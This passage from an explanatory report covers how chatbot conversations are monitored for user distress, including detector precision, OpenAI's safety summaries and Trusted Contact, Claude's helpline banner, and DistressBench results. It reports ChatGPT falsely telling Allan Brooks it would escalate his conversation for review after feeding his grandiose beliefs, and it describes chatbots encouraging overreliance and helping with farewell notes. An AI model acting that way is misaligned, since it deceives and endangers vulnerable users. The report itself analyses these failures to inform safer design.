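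The WildChat results also contain an apparent error. The cascade flagged 1.5% of replies, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The cascade flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so it should never flag more replies than the language model does alone.

On real Replika conversations, an estimated 76% of the cascade's flags were correct, compared with 38% for the regression alone, though both estimates have wide margins of error. Role-play was particularly difficult to classify. Used alone, the language model often flagged replies for claiming to have a body, but most of these contained stage directions, which may be fiction rather than claims about the assistant.

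Akpinar and colleagues then ran the cascade on conversations from *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on the real chat histories of people with delusions. When a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to show it too. The researchers think this supports monitoring whole conversations.

However, such clustering can occur without any change during a conversation. Suppose that in one of five equally long conversations, the chatbot claims emotions in half of its replies, at a steady rate throughout, and that it never does so in the other four. Overall, 10% of replies claim emotions, but after one such reply, the chance that the next one does too is 50%, five times as high. To find an escalating trajectory, the researchers would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation.

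The team also has not linked the eight behaviours to what later happened to users. They warn that a flag is not evidence of harm to a particular person and should not be used to judge individual users or conversations. Their detector is therefore better suited to comparing versions of an assistant than to deciding when someone needs help. It would also miss failures to act, such as ignoring a crisis or not advising a user to step away, because none of the eight behaviours covers them.

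*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. Signs that a user was relying too heavily on the chatbot, such as deferring to it on important decisions or having difficulty ending the conversation, appeared in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

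An alarm at the first such sign would therefore go off in 72 conversations, but at most 12 of them contained observable harm, so its precision would be no more than 17%. The researchers could observe only harm that appeared in the chats, so the true number of harmful conversations may be higher. They recommend responding to signs that recur or occur together.

The Replika test is the clearest reason to monitor both the user's and the chatbot's messages. GPT-5 judged 71.8% of Replika's supportive replies harmful when a simulated user stated an intention to do something dangerous, compared with 13.8% when the user expressed a harmful belief without such an intention. A monitor limited to Replika's messages would often detect the same warm support in both cases.

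## ChatGPT and Claude: monitoring for distress in deployed assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor conversations with ChatGPT and Claude for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to catch risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over many messages. These changes would not cover Dana, the invented user who was about to spend her savings during a manic episode, unless she also talked about hurting herself or someone else.

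### Notes carried from one chat to the next

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to interpret each request in light of the user's earlier messages, so that it responds more cautiously when an ordinary-looking question follows signs of distress. It may then refuse to give harmful details, try to calm the situation or direct the user towards help.

Some warning signs are spread over separate conversations. To connect them, OpenAI added "safety summaries", short factual notes about what a user said earlier. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but does not say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note and how long it should influence replies.

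Suppose Omar tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has given away his dog and written letters for his family to open after his death. On Thursday he starts a new chat and asks for help with a cheerful birthday message that his sister will receive next spring. The request looks harmless on its own, but if ChatGPT had a saved note from Monday's chat about the dog and the letters, it could ask him whether he is thinking of ending his life.

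The notes record facts, and OpenAI does not mention scoring mood from message to message. A mood curve would be misleading in Omar's case, because his valence rises between Monday and Thursday while his plan stays the same. Crisis services face the same problem when a chat turns friendly.

A factual note can also be wrong or out of date. If Omar had been describing a character in his novel and the note left that out, ChatGPT might treat him as suicidal in later chats. Users whose crisis has passed could be treated similarly until the note expires.

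### How much the replies improved

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvements. The second row is for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

| Where the warning signs appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
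| In separate conversations | 39% | 52% |

These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60% of cases, or from 60% to 90%, so ChatGPT could still be failing in 40% of cases or in only 10%. The starting rate can't have been above 67%, or a 50% gain would have taken it past 100%. ChatGPT therefore gave an unsatisfactory response in at least a third of these long suicide and self-harm tests before the update, or in at least half if OpenAI meant percentage points.

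The company also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most notes had small flaws, or that 83.5% were perfect and 16.5% got the lowest score of 1. The second case would be alarming because the notes affect later conversations.

OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing everyday replies written with and without the notes, and users had no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about ordinary quality but is weak evidence about false alarms, because the average preference would hardly change if one harmless chat in a thousand received an unnecessary crisis response.

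The announcement gives no recall or false positive rate for real conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how many users in danger the system misses, or how many others it wrongly treats as in danger.

### Trusted Contact and the people who review alerts

A cautious reply stays between ChatGPT and the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can bring in a friend or relative. It works in four steps:

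1. An adult user nominates another adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT informs the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
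4. If the reviewers decide that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in, but it contains no details of the chat.

Before any reviewer has looked at the case, ChatGPT warns the user that it might alert their contact. Reviewers can therefore stop a false alarm from reaching the contact, but not from reaching the user. For example, someone writing a song about suicide could be told that ChatGPT might alert their mother. For a person in real danger, though, the early warning may be the most useful step, because it gives them a reason to call the contact themselves.

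An hour is a long time in an emergency. At Cerebral, the daily median time from a crisis message to a specialist's review was 8 to 13 minutes, and a Crisis Text Line counsellor replied within 20 seconds to one texter who had taken an overdose. OpenAI presents Trusted Contact as a supplement to helplines and emergency services.

Reviewers may not be able to keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must read through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep pace with the disturbing content. These may not be the same people who review Trusted Contact alerts, but the two jobs are similar.

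The reviewers' work is also slow by design. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. People therefore make the judgement about change over time that an affective trajectory is meant to automate.

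Perhaps few people will set up ChatGPT's crisis feature. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setup could be difficult for someone in crisis. Users would ideally do it while they are well, but many don't expect to need it.

For teenagers, parents take the place of the trusted contact. They can link their account to their child's and may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not worked. The same week, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, had found that promised safeguards were not working.

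ChatGPT has also encouraged users' false beliefs about what happens after a conversation is flagged. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI. The case is from May 2025, before Trusted Contact existed, but users who believe help is coming may still stop looking for it.

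### Claude's helpline banner and its option to leave

In December 2025, Anthropic described a milder response. A small model scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs that a user may need support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects them, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support for the user's country.

The banner doesn't alert a relative, and a false alarm only briefly irritates the user, so Anthropic can reasonably show it on fairly weak evidence, including when someone is writing fiction about suicide. But a person in danger can ignore it.

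Claude can also end a conversation, but Anthropic designed this feature for abuse, not distress. Anthropic introduced it in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, largely as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters. Claude is supposed to end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when the user persists with abusive or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. The user can start a new chat immediately.

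Anthropic instructed Claude not to end conversations with people who may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. This matters because people in crisis can be hostile. Forecasters try to predict insults on Wikipedia, but an insult to a chatbot may come from someone desperate who has just received an unhelpful answer. A monitor that tracked only anger could not distinguish this person from someone who enjoys abusing the chatbot, and ending the conversation would be the wrong response to the desperate person.

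### Recognising distress without referring the user

Detecting a crisis is useful only if something helpful follows. Rein and colleagues' DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI released in October 2026, tests both. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that the chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to sources of help. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, puts this failure at about 35% of test conversations. (The headline mistakenly turns this into a share of chatbots.)

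Patrick Oathout, who leads safety at Scale AI, told reporters that the models tend to respond with kindness when they should say it is time to get help. Voss adds that referrals became less likely as conversations grew longer. But the benchmark provides little evidence about long conversations, because nearly all of its conversations have only one or three user messages.

Simulated audits suggest that models still miss distress when it is less obvious. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes struggle with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were also too willing to help with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Omar's birthday message is a milder example of the same problem.

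A lawsuit against OpenAI describes a case in which the company's system detected risk but the company did not respond effectively. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20. If these figures are right, a weekly count of flags would have shown the danger growing, without any measure of mood. The figures don't show how many other users, such as novelists or nurses, had similar counts without being in danger.

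Referring someone to a crisis line may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. The chatbot had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess suicide risk. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* similarly argues that chatbots should hand teenagers over to human care quickly instead of keeping them talking.

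OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time, to encourage users to contact a trusted person or professional, and to offer local crisis lines. This is the intended behaviour, and the DistressBench results concern how often models follow it.

### False alarms when danger is rare

The number of people involved makes human follow-up difficult. According to data OpenAI released in 2025, cited by NPR, 0.15% of users in any given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, so the same share would now be about 1.5 million people a week.

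Precision depends on this share. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The deferral rule that Kim and colleagues tested on Reddit disputes had a recall of 68.4% and a false positive rate of 26.7%. The table applies these rates to one million cases.

| Base rate | Correct alarms | Missed cases | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 342,000 | 158,000 | 133,500 | 72% |
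| 1% | 6,840 | 3,160 | 264,330 | 2.5% |
| 0.15% | 1,026 | 474 | 266,600 | 0.4% |

The forecaster performs equally well in all three rows. At a base rate of 0.15%, it raises about 260 false alarms for each correct one only because so many more people are safe.

For correct and false alarms to be equally common, the false positive rate would have to be

f = rb / (1 − b) = 0.684 × 0.0015 / 0.9985 ≈ 0.001

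or about 0.1%.

Neither input describes ChatGPT exactly. The 0.15% is a share of weekly users, not of conversations. If everyone had 20 conversations a week and each person at risk showed signs in only one, the base rate per conversation would be 0.0075%. The figure also covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint at their plans, who are harder to identify. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) quotes the co-founder of Mpathic, a testing company that AI labs pay for advice, as saying that almost all models struggled with subtler signals of risk.

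The Reddit error rates probably overstate false alarms for ChatGPT, because the civil conversations in that dataset are arguments, while many people use ChatGPT for recipes, spreadsheets and similar tasks. Cerebral's detector is a better guide to what is possible when most messages are routine. It raised 8 or 9 false alarms a day among roughly 3,300 messages, a false positive rate of about 0.26%. At that rate, with 95% recall and a base rate of 0.15%, about 35% of alarms would be correct.

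However, Cerebral's rate is per message. If a ChatGPT user sent 50 messages a week and each had an independent 0.26% chance of a false alarm, 12% of safe users would set off at least one in any given week. Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a crime writer, for example, would trigger the detector repeatedly. Fewer people would be affected, but some of them would get warnings often.

These rates also determine how many reviewers a company needs. Suppose 1% of a billion users set up Trusted Contact. Of these 10 million people, 15,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The next table assumes that recall stays at 68.4%, that reviewing each flagged person takes five minutes, and that a reviewer works 40 hours a week.

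| False positive rate | People flagged each week | Correct alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 2.7 million | 0.4% | about 5,600 |
| 1% | 110,000 | 9% | about 230 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 51% | about 42 |

A small team could handle only a workload close to that in the last row. Five minutes is not long to read a conversation in context, and meeting the one-hour target on nights and weekends would take more people.

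Recall is even harder to measure, because a company has to check conversations the system did not flag to find the cases it missed. If the system misses about a third of people at risk, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include roughly five of those missed people, though chance could easily make it two or ten. A precise estimate would therefore require checking the chats of hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of whom gave no cause for concern.

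### Privacy, unwanted help and hidden distress

OpenAI doesn't show the conversation to trusted contacts or parents who receive an alert, and its reviewers work under confidentiality rules with restricted access to user data. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not always reflect what someone is experiencing, but says a trained person reviews each one before it is sent.

People also read private chats for reasons other than safety review. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. A user deciding whether to mention suicidal thoughts may not care whether someone would read the chat for safety review or to improve a model.

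False alarms can also lead to unwanted emergency calls. OpenAI describes notifying the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, it describes directing users to helplines or emergency services and, where users have set this up, alerting parents or a trusted contact. This approach to self-harm makes a police visit over a misread message less likely, but a frightened relative who receives a vague alert may still call the police. The contact could also be someone who has become abusive since the user nominated them, such as a partner. Users can remove a contact at any time, though someone in crisis may not think to do so.

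The formula used earlier for warnings in online disputes gives a rough idea of which responses are justified. At a precision of 0.4%, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if it does about 260 times as much good when the alarm is correct as it does harm when the alarm is false. A banner with a helpline number could plausibly meet that standard, since it may save a life and delays other users by only a few seconds, but a message to someone's mother probably could not. At a precision of 50%, the good only has to exceed the harm, so a message to a trusted person is much easier to defend. It therefore makes sense to offer helplines on weak evidence but involve other people only after a careful review.

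This calculation assumes that users keep writing as they did before. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, suggests that those most at risk may find ways to avoid triggering the system. That is speculation, but the effect could be large. If 20 of every 100 people who now disclose suicidal plans stopped doing so, a monitor with 68.4% recall would identify 55 of the original 100 instead of 68. The 20 who stopped would also lose whatever benefit they got from talking openly.

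Rottenberg's case supports both sides of this argument. She hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist but wrote about them to ChatGPT, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. She might not have told it about them if she had expected it to alert someone. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Trusted Contact, which did not exist then, would have helped only if Rottenberg had chosen someone in advance, and people who hide their distress from everyone they know are probably the least likely to choose someone.
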